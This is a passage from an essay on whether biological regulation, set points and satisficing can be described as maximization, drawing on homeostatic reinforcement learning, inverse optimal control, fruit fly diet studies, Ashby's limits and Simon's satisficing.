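The sum in the last bracket is the animal's discounted deviation. The animal cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by making this sum as small as possible. With γ at 0.9, the first animal's discounted deviation is 2.9 and its total reward is 5.71. The second animal's are 17.1 and 4.29, so discounting gives the steady path a higher total reward than the erratic one. The same algebra works for any number of steps.

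In their review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) repeat the result and agree that it requires discounting. Keramati and Gutkin draw a stronger conclusion, that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, which would explain why they do so. But the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a *change* in drive. If each animal instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, the first would score −3 over the same three steps and the second −18, without any discounting. So unless animals' brains compute reward as drive reduction, the proof does not explain why they should discount.

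Heavy discounting can also work against stability. With γ at 0.5, drives of 1, 0, 12 and 0 give a discounted deviation of 4, while drives of 4, 3, 2 and 0 give 6. The animal would choose the first path, even if a drive of 12 were outside its tolerance range and would kill it.

The proof in the 2014 paper covers paths that end at the set point. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that the internal state in that model stays fixed when the agent does nothing, so an agent at its set point would never need to eat again. They let the state drift continuously, as an animal's does when it burns energy, and found that the equivalence still holds. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), a simulated agent learns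 to keep two resources near their set points while coping with fatigue and the need for sleep.

Other researchers treat regulation as a special case of optimization. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) give an agent a running total of its gains so that it can aim for a particular final total instead of the largest one. They trained one agent that could finish the video game *Pong* with any score they specified within a range.

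Boland's defender of maximization needed no proof to say that a regulator maximizes its closeness to a target. The homeostatic theory is a stronger claim, that animals' brains compute this reward and learn from it. Keramati and Gutkin point to nerve pathways and hormones through which hunger changes the activity of dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think signal the difference between expected and actual reward. If Keramati and Gutkin are right, drive reduction is more than an as-if representation.

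### Acting before the error appears

Evidence that animals act before an error occurs counts against the simplest feedback loops. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment described by Keramati and Gutkin, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue, before their temperature fell.

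A loop that responds only to the present error could not make an animal warm up when the cue appeared, since the error was zero at that point. A reward-seeking animal could respond this way because warming up early reduces the total deviation over the following hours. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response.

Fever poses a similar problem for a loop with a fixed set point, because the loop would cool a feverish body immediately. Yoshida and colleagues explain that an animal minimizing its deviations over the long run may temporarily accept a higher temperature if the heat helps to defeat an infection that would otherwise disturb other variables for longer.

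But anticipation doesn't prove that animals maximize reward, because the theory of allostasis, or predictive regulation, can explain it without reward. In this account, the body anticipates a demand and adjusts its set point in advance, then corrects the resulting error in the usual way. Keramati and Gutkin think their theory makes different predictions, because allostasis treats anticipation as a reflex. On their theory, an animal should also be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold.

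They propose another test, in which a lever delivers one gram of a substance per press for an hour and then only an eighth of a gram. In their model, the animal waits as long as usual after its last large dose and then gets much less than it expected, so it presses rapidly until it reaches its set point and then settles into a steady rhythm, faster than before. In the older feedback model, the animal changes from the slow rhythm to the fast one without the burst. However, in the version of the older model used in this comparison, the animal acts only to keep the level above the set point, while in theirs it tries to keep the level as close to the set point as possible. A burst would be evidence against that particular feedback loop, but a loop with a different rule might also produce one.

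The theory also covers only part of what Bateson had in mind. Nobody has identified a sensor or a set point for conflict in a marriage, for example. Keramati and Gutkin say the theory applies to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and that extending it to social rewards remains a challenge.

### Regulators that waste effort

The homeostatic proof shows that the best reward-seeker is also the best regulator, but not that a regulator found in nature is the best one. The loop that corrected half its error each hour left a deviation of 10 after the first hour, although it might have removed the whole error at once. Perhaps larger corrections have drawbacks that a more complete objective would include. The defense of maximization then depends on whether every regulator that works is optimal under some reasonable objective of this kind.

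In a 1964 paper, "When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?", the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that some feedback rules that stabilize a linear system do not minimize any meaningful cost, and he identified the ones that do. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (Karafyllis, Vokos and Krstic, 2024) summarizes his result. For a linear system, a meaningful cost adds a penalty for distance from the target, which grows as the square of that distance, to a penalty for the effort of correction, which grows as the square of that effort.

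A broom balanced on a fingertip gives a simple example. Let *x* be how far it leans from upright. Left alone, it falls faster the further it leans. If *x*′ is the rate at which the lean changes and *u* is the push that the finger applies, a simplified equation is

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

Suppose the push is always *k* times the lean, in the opposite direction, so that *u* = −*kx*. Then *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x*. The number *k*, called the gain, measures how strongly the regulator responds to an error. The broom falls if *k* is less than 1 and returns to upright if *k* is greater than 1. A higher gain brings it back faster.

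Suppose the broom starts with a lean of one unit. Adding up the squared lean over all later time gives 1/(2(*k* − 1)). The squared push is *k*² times the squared lean, so its total is *k*²/(2(*k* − 1)).

| Gain | Total squared lean | Total squared push |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2.67 |

A gain of 1.5 keeps the broom up, but a gain of 2 does better on both lean and effort. With a gain of 1.5, the regulator pushes more gently at any given lean, but the lean lasts so long that it uses more effort in total. So 1.5 cannot be the best gain for someone who cares about both lean and effort, however they weigh the two.

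In general, let the cost be *q* times the squared lean plus *r* times the squared push. The total is then (*q* + *rk*²)/(2(*k* − 1)). Setting its derivative with respect to *k* to zero shows that a gain of *k* is optimal when

*q* = *rk*(*k* − 2)

With *r* equal to 1, a gain of 3 is optimal when *q* is 3, and a gain of 2 is optimal when *q* is 0. The second case also requires that the broom end upright, because otherwise the optimal plan would be to let it fall. For any gain between 1 and 2, *q* is negative (−0.75 at a gain of 1.5).

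So a gain of 1.5 does minimize a cost function, but one that rewards leaning. Without any other requirement, letting the broom fall would lower the cost without limit, since the reward for leaning would keep growing while the finger did no work. The function selects a gain of 1.5 only if the analyst also requires the broom to return to upright. That requirement then expresses the regulator's whole purpose, which the function contradicts.

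*The regular indefinite linear quadratic optimal control problem* (2019) discusses costs of this kind, which can be negative. If the system must end at its target, the best rule comes from the largest solution of the governing equation, the only one that can produce stability. Here, *k*(*k* − 2) = −0.75 has two solutions, gains of 0.5 and 1.5, and only the larger keeps the broom up.

A defender of maximization can reply that we restricted the cost too much. Suppose the regulator's aim is to avoid sudden movements, so that the cost is the square of the broom's speed plus a quarter of the squared lean:

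(*x*′)² + 0.25*x*²

Both penalties are now positive, and the best gain is exactly 1.5. A gain of 2 would bring the broom back faster but at a higher total cost. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves a similar but more general result for linear systems that change in discrete steps: every stabilizing feedback rule minimizes some quadratic cost on the state and the control together, and this cost is positive whenever either is nonzero.

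According to the same work, minimizing a cost inferred from a regulator's behavior does not always reproduce that behavior. The fitting procedure can succeed even when the regulator's original rule does not stabilize the system, but the rule that minimizes the fitted cost is then a stabilizing one.

Whether a regulator is optimal therefore depends on which costs are allowed. A gain of 1.5 is suboptimal if the only costs allowed are penalties on lean and effort, but optimal if leaning can be rewarded or speed penalized. Watching the broom return to upright doesn't show which of these costs, if any, the regulator was built to minimize.

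Changing the broom might distinguish the three descriptions, which agree perfectly about the first broom. Suppose a new broom falls twice as readily, so that *x*′ = 2*x* + *u*. A regulator with a fixed gain of 1.5 would let it fall. One that minimized the speed cost would raise its gain to 2.5. One that minimized the cost with the reward for leaning, and still had to end upright, would raise its gain to about 3.8.

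The same kind of test applies to regulation in animals. Keramati and Gutkin consider the "settling point" theory, which holds that an apparent set point may be only the level at which opposing processes balance, like the 90 in the calcium example. They reply that such a system can always be redescribed as minimizing an energy function whose lowest point is at the settling point. For the calcium loop, this function would be (*x* − 90)². But if the hourly loss doubled from 5 to 10, the level would settle at 80, and the function would have to change. The original description, with a set point of 100 and a correction of half the error, predicts the new level without any change.

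### Flies that balance two nutrients

Animals need to regulate several nutrients at once, and most foods contain more than one. Nutritional biologists study this by plotting the protein an animal has eaten against the carbohydrate it has eaten. Each food has a fixed ratio of the two, so an animal that eats only one food moves along a straight line from the origin. An animal with two foods can reach any point between their lines by eating some of each. If animals offered different pairs of foods all end up at about the same mixture, biologists call it their intake target.

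Lee, Simpson and colleagues (2008), in *Lifespan and reproduction in Drosophila*, used this method to compare what fruit flies choose with what is best for them. They first housed 1,008 mated females separately and fed each of them one of 28 liquid diets for life, combining seven ratios of protein to carbohydrate with four concentrations. They measured what each fly drank from a tiny glass tube and counted its eggs every three days until it died.

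| What was measured | Best ratio of protein to carbohydrate |
|---|---|
| Lifespan | 1:16 |
| Eggs over a lifetime | 1:4 |
| Eggs per day | 1:2 |

No diet was best on all three measures. A fly on 1:4 laid more eggs than one on 1:16 but died sooner. A fly on 1:2 laid faster than one on 1:4, but her life was so much shorter that she laid fewer eggs in total. Ratios above 1:2 reduced all three measures.

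In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues let 225 flies choose between a tube of yeast solution, which supplied protein and some carbohydrate, and a tube of sugar solution. Each solution came in three strengths, making nine pairings. In four of the pairings, the flies converged on a protein-to-carbohydrate ratio of about 1:4, which had maximized lifetime egg production in the first experiment.

To do this, they had to change how much of each solution they drank. The yeast was 45% protein and 24% carbohydrate, so a fly needed about 1.56 grams of sugar for every gram of yeast to reach 1:4. With both solutions at full strength, she would drink 1.56 times as much sugar solution as yeast solution. If the yeast solution was diluted to a quarter of its strength, she would have to drink four times as much of it. A fly that drank a fixed volume from each tube, or always preferred the sweeter one,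 would have missed the target in most of the pairings.

In the other five pairings, the flies compensated only partly. When the sugar was dilute, they drank somewhat more of it but also took more yeast for the carbohydrate it contained, and so ate more protein than the target. The further they were from the target, the shorter their lives. Lee and colleagues think the flies probably missed the target partly because a fly can hold only a limited volume. With both solutions at their weakest, reaching 1:4 would have required nearly twice the volume needed when the yeast was weak and the sugar strong.

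These results fit both regulation and maximization, at different levels. The flies behaved as if defending a target diet, the one that maximized lifetime egg production, which was the measure closest to fitness. Natural selection could have produced a set point of 1:4 without giving flies any means of comparing diets or predicting how many eggs they would lay. The match is approximate because the first experiment tested no ratios between 1:8 and 1:4 or between 1:4 and 1:2.

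The results complicate Bateson's claim that biological goods have a best amount for the organism. A fly's best diet is 1:16 if what is good for her is a long life, and 1:4 if it is producing offspring, and she doesn't choose 1:16. The target that a regulator defends may therefore not be the best amount for the animal.

### Later studies of the flies

The lifespan result has held up in several other experiments. In *Sex-specific effects of protein and carbohydrate intake on reproduction but not lifespan*, Jensen, McClure and colleagues (2015) found that both male and female flies lived longest on a diet high in carbohydrate and low in protein. The same diet also maximized the rate at which males produced offspring, so males did not face the conflict that Lee and colleagues found in females. *Mapping sex differences in the effects of protein and carbohydrates on lifespan* put the best ratio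 for lifespan at 1:15.93 in males and 1:15.88 in females, almost exactly the original 1:16.

One possible flaw in the first study is that the females mated only at the start. *Drosophila* females can run short of sperm, which may reduce their egg-laying and so extend their lives. *Diet has independent effects on the pace and shape of aging*, which reanalyzes the original data, raises this problem but notes that Jensen and colleagues got almost identical results from flies that mated repeatedly.

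Other studies found the peaks in different places. *Diet‐induced plasticity of life‐history traits and gene expression* reports that flies from a genetically varied population lived longer on a protein-to-carbohydrate ratio of 0.7 than on 0.2 (1:5), which is close to the mixture that Lee's flies chose. The longer-lived flies therefore ate far more protein, the opposite of Lee's result. In the marula fruit fly, a different species, *Effects of macronutrient intake on the lifespan and fecundity* found that females lived longest with no protein and laid the most eggs over their lives at 1:6. But these two peaks were close together on the graph, so a long-lived female could also lay many eggs.

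*A dietary sterol trade-off determines lifespan responses to dietary restriction* challenges the explanation of the lifespan peak. The researchers fed flies an artificial diet in which each nutrient could be changed separately. With carbohydrate held constant, median lifespan was 43 days at the lowest level of protein, 66 at the middle level and 49 at the highest, while egg production rose steadily with protein. Judged by lifespan, then, there is clearly a best amount of protein. The researchers attribute this to sterols, such as cholesterol, which flies need for both eggs and survival and have to get from food. They argue that protein shortens a fly's life by diverting scarce sterols into eggs. If they are right, the best amount of protein for a long life should rise when the diet contains more sterol.

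This would not undermine the finding that flies defend a target, but it does suggest that the ratio that maximizes lifespan or egg production depends on what else is in the food. Researchers could raise the sterol content and see whether the flies' chosen ratio also changes. If the best ratio for lifetime egg production changed but the flies stayed at 1:4, they would be following a set point that no longer maximized anything of obvious value to them.

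### When the animal gets too much

A useful test is what an animal does when it has more of a good than its set point. If more is always better, the animal should keep the surplus. If the value levels off, it has no reason to spend effort removing the surplus. A regulator that corrects errors in both directions should remove the surplus by excreting it, moving away from its source or eating less at the next meal. But some control loops correct only shortages, like a heater without a cooling system, and an animal with such a loop would simply wait for the surplus to run down.

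An animal with unbalanced food may have to eat too much of one nutrient to get enough of another. Suppose an insect's daily target is 10 units of protein and 40 of carbohydrate, but its only food contains equal amounts of each. It can stop at 10 units of each and be 30 units short of carbohydrate, or continue to 40 of each and eat 30 units too much protein.

An insect that could discard protein without any disadvantage should eat until it had taken in 40 units of each nutrient. One that regulated only protein should stop at 10. If it minimized the sum of the two squared errors, it would stop at 25, with 15 units too much protein and 15 too little carbohydrate. If an excess of protein mattered three times as much as a shortage of carbohydrate, it would stop at 17.5. The stopping point therefore shows how the animal weighs one error against the other.

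This is a problem for the claim that regulators need no ranking. Separate loops for protein and carbohydrate would conflict at 20 units, with one stopping intake and the other continuing it. The conflict has to be resolved somehow, and a drive that combines the two errors could do it. But the animal could also resolve it without comparing outcomes, if two opposing signals cancelled out at some level of intake. The fruit flies that took in extra protein to get carbohydrate from yeast may have been making this kind of compromise, although the limit on how much they could drink makes it hard to be sure.

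We can try to distinguish a simple loop from a maximizer by changing the penalty for removing a surplus. In the earlier example, someone with 16 units and a best amount of 10 stopped at 12 when the penalty was 4 per unit removed. An animal that weighed its squared error against the same penalty should also stop at 12, but it should continue to 11 if the penalty fell to 2. A loop that corrects as long as there is an error would return to 10 under either penalty, if the animal had the strength.

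Palatable food makes this test harder to interpret, because animals may overeat without any change in their set points. Keramati and Gutkin model such food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward of each portion. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, a portion contains 2 units and the bonus is 8, the animal behaves exactly as if its set point had risen by 2 units, or as if it had underestimated its internal level by 2 units. An experimenter who saw it resist losing those 2 units might conclude that it was defending a higher target. Switching to bland food should help because it removes the bonus. The animal should then return to its old level, unless a lasting change in its set point keeps it at the new one.

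Suppose an animal has learned that a cue comes before a day without food, and an experimenter gives the cue and then overfeeds it. A loop with a fixed set point should start to remove the excess at once. An animal that minimizes its deviations over the coming days should keep some of the excess, because it will soon make up for a shortage. An animal whose set point rises when it expects a shortage should also keep some. Keeping the excess would therefore be evidence against a fixed set point, but it wouldn't show that the animal maximizes anything.

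## Staying within limits without ranking what lies inside them

A regulator with a set point corrects departures from a single value. Under Bateson's 1949 wording, an animal only has to keep each supply within tolerable limits. A heater that keeps a room at 20 degrees switches on when the temperature falls to 19, but a heater that only has to stop the pipes from freezing stays off at 19, 12 or 5 degrees, and those temperatures are equally good for its purpose. If organisms work like the second heater, they have a tolerance range but no best value inside it.

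Bateson's clearest example of a limit is the village rule against selling an animal for less than it cost. Suppose the village paid 50 coins for a cow. The rule excludes an offer of 48 but allows offers of 55 and 70 without ranking them. This doesn't show that the villagers were indifferent to prices above the minimum, and they would presumably have taken the 70.

Cases where the price is below the floor give better evidence. If cattle prices fall to 48 and nobody expects them to recover, someone who wants the largest possible treasury will sell, because the original price doesn't affect what the cow can fetch now. The village's rule forbade such a sale, so it would sometimes have cost the village money.

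The Balinese also had a way to limit hostility. Two men who had quarreled could register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative, agreeing that whichever of them spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering. Bateson thinks this agreement, which was not meant to make them friends, may have kept their relationship as it was.

Bateson adds that the Balinese avoided impermissible actions and gave permissible ones a more or less neutral value, which sounds like setting limits without ranking the actions inside them. But they also valued culturally correct actions aesthetically, so even in his own example people cared about more than staying within the rules.

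### What Ashby wrote

Bateson took his general argument for limits from W. Ross Ashby. He cites Ashby's short note "Effect of Controls on Stability" (*Nature*, February 1945) for two claims. The first is that a complex system lasts only if something keeps any variable from being maximized, because a continued increase in any variable leads to irreversible changes. The second is that some variables must be free to change. A steam engine won't keep a steady speed if someone clamps the moving weights of its governor, and a tightrope walker will fall if he can't vary the force he exerts on his pole.

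Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* (1952), which cites the 1945 note, supports the claim about freedom to change. In one of its worked examples, three variables affect each other and return to rest after a disturbance. Holding the third constant stops the other two from returning to rest. The broom on the fingertip falls for the same reason if the finger stops moving.

The book gives less support to the claim about maximization. Ashby defines an animal's essential variables as those closely related to its survival and to each other, so that a marked change in one sooner or later produces marked changes in the rest. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 mm Hg to 30, he will soon die. An experimenter can identify the essential variables without deciding what is good for the animal, by changing each variable and seeing whether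 the animal recovers or turns into something very different. In Ashby's terms, an animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and behavior is adaptive if it keeps them there.

So an animal can't survive if an essential variable with an upper limit keeps rising. But Bateson's version covers every variable, and some, such as the number of breaths an animal has taken, rise harmlessly throughout its life.

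Maximizing a variable also differs from letting it increase forever. An animal that stored as much fat as it could survive carrying would maximize its fat within the limits. So Ashby's definitions rule out unlimited growth in essential variables, which is a weaker conclusion than Bateson's.

Ashby doesn't always treat the values inside the limits as equal, either. He gives limits for blood glucose of about 0.06% and 0.18%, and his definition of survival doesn't distinguish between concentrations in that range. But when he argues that houses help people regulate their essential variables, he writes that window glass keeps the light nearer the optimum, and that the optimum amount of smoke in a room is zero.

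Ashby also asks whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and says the question is not easily answered. He thinks survival is the proper measure for primitive organisms and at least some human activities.

### States from which an animal can still survive

An animal can be within its limits now but have no way to stay within them. Imagine an antelope that loses one unit of water an hour and dies if it has less than ten. With 30 units, it can walk for 20 hours. If the nearest river is 15 hours away, it can get there and stay beside it. If the river is 25 hours away, the antelope is still healthy now but will die whatever it does.

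The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of such cases, called viability theory. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits from then on. If the antelope has *w* units of water and is *h* hours from the river, it is in the kernel when

*w* − *h* ≥ 10

The kernel explains why an animal should act before it reaches a limit, but it doesn't identify a best action. The antelope 15 hours from the river has five hours to spare, so it can leave now or graze for four hours first. Aubin suggested that a system might carry on as it is until its viability is at stake. An animal that did this would look idle for long periods and then change its behaviour suddenly, whereas a regulator with a set point would respond to every error.

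The defender of maximization can rewrite this as maximization too, by scoring a course of action 1 if it stays within the limits and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving now and grazing for four hours both score 1, while grazing for six hours scores 0, so an antelope that survives has maximized the score.

This function is less empty than the one for the man who ate seven plums, because it predicts that the antelope will leave within five hours. But that prediction comes entirely from the limit, the distance and the rate of water loss, not from the scores. The scores also give a doomed antelope no reason to prefer ten more hours of life to one, since everything it can do scores 0.

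### When survival is uncertain

The same scores can distinguish between courses of action when the outcome is uncertain, because the expected score of each course is then its probability of survival. Suppose the antelope has a one in ten chance of finding its path blocked and needing three extra hours. If it leaves now, it survives either way. If it grazes for four hours first, it has only one hour to spare, so its chance of survival is 0.9. The two courses are no longer equally good, although the limits haven't changed.

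Bateson recognized the value of such a margin. His 1963 essay "The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution" describes a man who moves from sea level to high altitude. At first the man pants and his heart races. As he acclimatizes, his heart and lungs regain their spare capacity for other emergencies. He was within his tolerance range all along, but before he acclimatized he was less able to cope with anything else.

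A creature could also take account of the odds without trying to make them as good as possible. Suppose a village can store its grain in two ways. The cheaper way gives it a 0.99 chance of surviving the year, and the other gives it a 0.999 chance. If the village considers any chance above 0.95 good enough, it can choose the cheaper way and spend the savings on a ceremony. If it cares only about maximizing its chance of survival, it must choose the safer way, no matter how good the ceremony would have been.

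No scores for surviving and perishing can turn the "good enough" rule into maximizing expected value. If survival scores higher, a 0.999 chance of surviving must rank above a 0.99 chance. If the scores are equal, a 0.5 chance is as good as either. A defender could assign a score of 1 to every policy with a chance above 0.95, but that would score the odds instead of what happens to the village.

A more complete objective, one that includes the value of the ceremony, could explain why the village chooses the less safe store. If survival is worth 1,000 and the safer store adds 0.009 to its probability, the added safety is worth 9. Under this objective, the village should give up any ceremony worth less than 9. A village that applied the threshold would hold even a ceremony worth 1, so the two explanations make different predictions.

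Both rules also depend on the period they cover. If the yearly chances stay the same for 50 years, the village has a 61% chance of surviving the whole period with the cheaper store and a 95.1% chance with the safer one. A village that requires 95% over 50 years must therefore reject the cheaper store, even though it easily passes the test for one year.

Maximizing the chance of surviving *forever* fails in a different way. If each store's yearly risk stays constant, however small, that chance is zero with either store. A maximizer would need another objective to prefer the safer store, such as the expected number of years until disaster. That is about 100 with the cheaper store and 1,000 with the safer one.

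Bateson concedes the point about his umpire when he writes "maximize the chances." But he offered the phrase as a restatement of the umpire's wish for a steady state, and that wish doesn't require maximizing. An umpire could also keep the game going by stepping in only when a player was close to bankruptcy, without trying to improve odds that were already good.

Bateson's description of real villages is closer to that. He says that a village or some other body steps in "from time to time" to correct infractions, whereas restraints in competitive societies must act continually. When he asked what would happen if a poor man refused to perform an expensive rite, the first answer was that the village would lend the man the money.

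Still, occasional intervention is weak evidence against maximization, because a village that wanted the best odds might also act rarely if each intervention carried its own risks. Lavish spending on ceremonies also doesn't show that the Balinese were willing to accept a greater risk, since Bateson says that even those they considered poor were in no danger of starving.

### A game with nothing to win

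The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin and the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport applied a similar idea to evolution in a 1974 article, "An Optimal Strategy of Evolution". They compared evolution to what they called an existential game, in which players can never cash in their chips and leave. Chips are useful only for staying in the game, so the only payoff is to go on playing.

A simple gamble shows how this changes the best strategy. A woman with 10 chips bets on fair coin tosses against an opponent with 90, until one of them has all 100. Whether she stakes 1 chip on each toss or 10, her average winnings are zero and she has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. But the game lasts 900 tosses on average with the small stakes and 9 with the large ones. So she should make small bets if she cares about staying in the game, but has no reason to prefer either stake if she cares only about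 her average winnings.

A game with nothing to win can still have a best strategy, as the title of Slobodkin and Rapoport's article implies. Mathematicians study games whose only final payoffs are 0 and 1, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Game of survival* traces them to the gambler's ruin problem. Because such a game may never end, its designer has to assign endless play a value between 0 and 1. That value would be 1 for Slobodkin and Rapoport's players but 0 for a gambler who cares only about ruining her opponent, so she might play differently.

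Evolution is less clearly a game of this kind. Every organism dies, so the player that continues has to be a lineage or a species. In 1961, Richard Lewontin had already treated evolution as a game between a species and nature. He proposed that the species should adopt the strategy with the highest worst-case chance of survival, which game theorists call a maximin strategy. But natural selection also acts among individuals within a species, and the individuals that leave the most descendants may not be the ones that most improve the species' chance of survival.

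In a hypothetical line of cautious animals, each animal leaves one descendant per generation and faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing it. In a bold line, each leaves 1.1 on average and faces a 1 in 100 risk of losing them all. If disaster strikes each animal separately, the bold line grows by about 9% per generation and the cautious one slowly shrinks. But if relatives share the same risks, so that each disaster destroys a whole line at once, survival matters more than growth, because the bold line has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations, compared with 90% for the cautious line.

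Van Valen proposed a different payoff in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*. He held that natural selection maximizes the expected energy available for growth and reproduction. On his account, this mostly leads to strategies with the best average result over short periods and to maximin strategies over long ones. Avoiding the worst outcome is then one way of maximizing expected energy, as Bateson's critics would expect.

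Selection can also produce a range within which all outcomes are equally good. *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism* (2018) examines a model in which individuals rarely get a chance to win anything. Most have nothing, so an individual that wins even a little is richer than its neighbors, and winning more brings no further advantage. Selection therefore favors strategies that minimize the risk of getting nothing, even if they reduce the average payoff.

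When the individuals play a bargaining game, many strategies do equally well because they are equally good at avoiding the outcome that matters. Generous strategies can therefore persist under selection.

Other biologists include extinction in an ordinary optimization. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) adds the chance of extinction to a model of organisms that spread their risks. It supports the usual criterion of maximizing the expected logarithm of growth. This is equivalent to maximizing the geometric mean that Boyce and Perrins used for great tits.

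### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, who doubted that people always maximize, thought that a simple creature could survive without comparing its needs on a single scale. In a 1956 article, he imagined an organism that can see only a short distance and has to find food before it starves. It explores until it sees something it needs, then goes to it. Simon argued that such an organism can meet several needs without the senses or intelligence to find the best path, and he called this kind of choice satisficing.

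Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, expresses the idea as a rule. If *f*(*x*) is the value of option *x*, a satisficer accepts any option for which

*f*(*x*) ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold no higher than the value of the best option available. Maximizing is the special case in which θ equals that highest value. This reverses the standard objection to Bateson, because it treats maximizing as one form of satisficing.

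Economists often reply that a satisficer is optimizing if you include the cost of searching. In Simon's 1955 example, a house seller sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and each one costs 2 to obtain.

| Lowest acceptable offer | Average accepted offer | Average search cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
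| 70 | 85 | 6.7 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 20 | 75 |

The best threshold is 80. If the seller already has an offer of *r*, one more offer would improve on it by (100 − *r*)²/200 on average. At 80 this is 2, the cost of another offer. If each offer cost 8 instead, the best threshold would fall to 60, and a seller who still insisted on 80 because it seemed like a decent price would not be optimizing. The search-cost explanation is therefore testable, as long as someone can measure the costs independently.

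But the seller can't calculate the threshold without knowing the range of offers and the cost of obtaining them. Finding out takes time, and she needs still more information to decide well how much research to do. The economist Sidney Winter raised this problem for the idea that firms choose the most profitable amount of information to collect. If every decision has to rest on an optimal decision about how long to deliberate, nobody can begin deliberating.

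A seller has to stop deliberating at some point without having shown that it was the best time to stop. One reply is that the stakes soon become too small to matter. If she sets her threshold at 70 instead of 80, she loses only 1.7 on average, so it isn't worth spending more than that to correct the mistake. But she would have to do the calculation to know that the loss is so small.

The regress is a problem for the claim that people *reach* their decisions by optimizing, but it doesn't affect an as-if representation of those decisions. An observer who knows the offers and costs can check whether 80 was the best threshold, regardless of how the seller chose it.

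The philosopher David Schmidtz argued that satisficing in one part of life can help a person optimize over the whole. A woman who has a week to find both a house and a job might allow two days for the house and take the first suitable one. She knows she could probably find a better house, but she settles because looking longer would take time from her other aim, finding a job.

An animal that needs food, water and sleep may be in a similar position. Keeping each within limits could give it the best chance of staying alive, even if it never seeks the ideal amount of any of them. It would then have tolerance ranges for its separate needs and an objective for its whole life. But Schmidtz's argument doesn't show that such an objective must exist, since a person could also be content with a life that is good enough.

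According to Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond*, Simon was describing how people with limited reasoning powers choose, while the philosopher Michael Slote went further and claimed that satisficing can be rational without qualification. Jitendranath suggests rewriting Slote's view as a form of optimizing in which the person chooses whatever is "most good enough". A satisficer can reject this by saying that an option only has to pass a threshold, but he then faces the familiar complaint that any threshold is arbitrary.

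The complaint applies to the village's figure of 0.95, which could as easily have been 0.94 or 0.96, but not to the antelope's ten units of water, because the antelope dies below that amount. Ashby's method of finding essential variables locates such limits by experiment. "Good enough" is therefore easiest to defend where falling short means death, but even there somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable once survival is uncertain.

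Tyson suggests that thresholds arise because people have a ranking of their options but perceive less of it when the list is long. In his example, four options, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A man offered all four sees only that *w* is worse than the others, so he will accept *x*, *y* or *z*. When *w* is missing, he sees that *z* is better than both *x* and *y*, and he accepts only *z*.

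No fixed function of the options is maximized by every choice this man makes. If he accepts *x* when *z* is available, *x* must score at least as high as *z*, but if he rejects *x* in favor of *z* on the shorter list, *x* must score lower. A satisficer with the same threshold for every list would be easier to describe as a maximizer, by scoring 1 for each acceptable option and 0 for the rest. A defender of maximization could still treat "*x* from a list of four" and "*x* from a list of three" as different options, just as Dasgupta and colleagues separated stew in cold weather from stew in hot weather. But the man's own ranking never changed, and *z* was the best option for him on both lists.

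## Values that no single function can represent

Tyson's man had a ranking of his options but sometimes failed to see it. Someone whose values don't form a ranking that numbers could match is a harder case for the standard objection to Bateson. The claim that a person maximizes something in all her choices requires a function that ranks everything she might have to choose between, not just one that peaks at the best amount of calcium. Some sets of preferences have no such function.

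### What a function requires

A function V represents someone's preferences if V(*x*) is at least as large as V(*y*) exactly when she considers *x* at least as good as *y*. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so her preferences must be complete, meaning that of any two options, she considers one at least as good as the other. Her preferences must also be transitive, because the order of numbers is. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) states the textbook result that both conditions are necessary for such a function to exist but together are not always sufficient.

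They are sufficient if the number of options is finite, because each option can then be scored by the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If *A* is better than *B* and *C*, which are tied, the scores are 3, 2 and 2.

When amounts can vary continuously, no function can represent some preferences, even some over a single good that has a best amount. Suppose a woman wants her calcium as close to five units as possible, and prefers the larger of two amounts equally far from five. She ranks six units above four, four above seven, and seven above three. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no function represents them.

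To see why, suppose V did. V(6) would be higher than V(4), leaving a gap between the two numbers. V(7) would be higher than V(3), leaving another gap entirely below the first. Every distance from five would have its own gap, and no two gaps would overlap. Each gap would contain at least one fraction. But mathematicians can put all the fractions in a list and cannot do the same with all the distances between 0 and 5, so there are too many distances for each to have its own gap.

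In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu used this kind of reasoning to argue that no single function can represent lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. An animal with such preferences might compare two situations by oxygen first and consider food only if the oxygen was exactly equal. It would prefer 3.01 units of oxygen and no food to 3 units of oxygen and a hundred meals.

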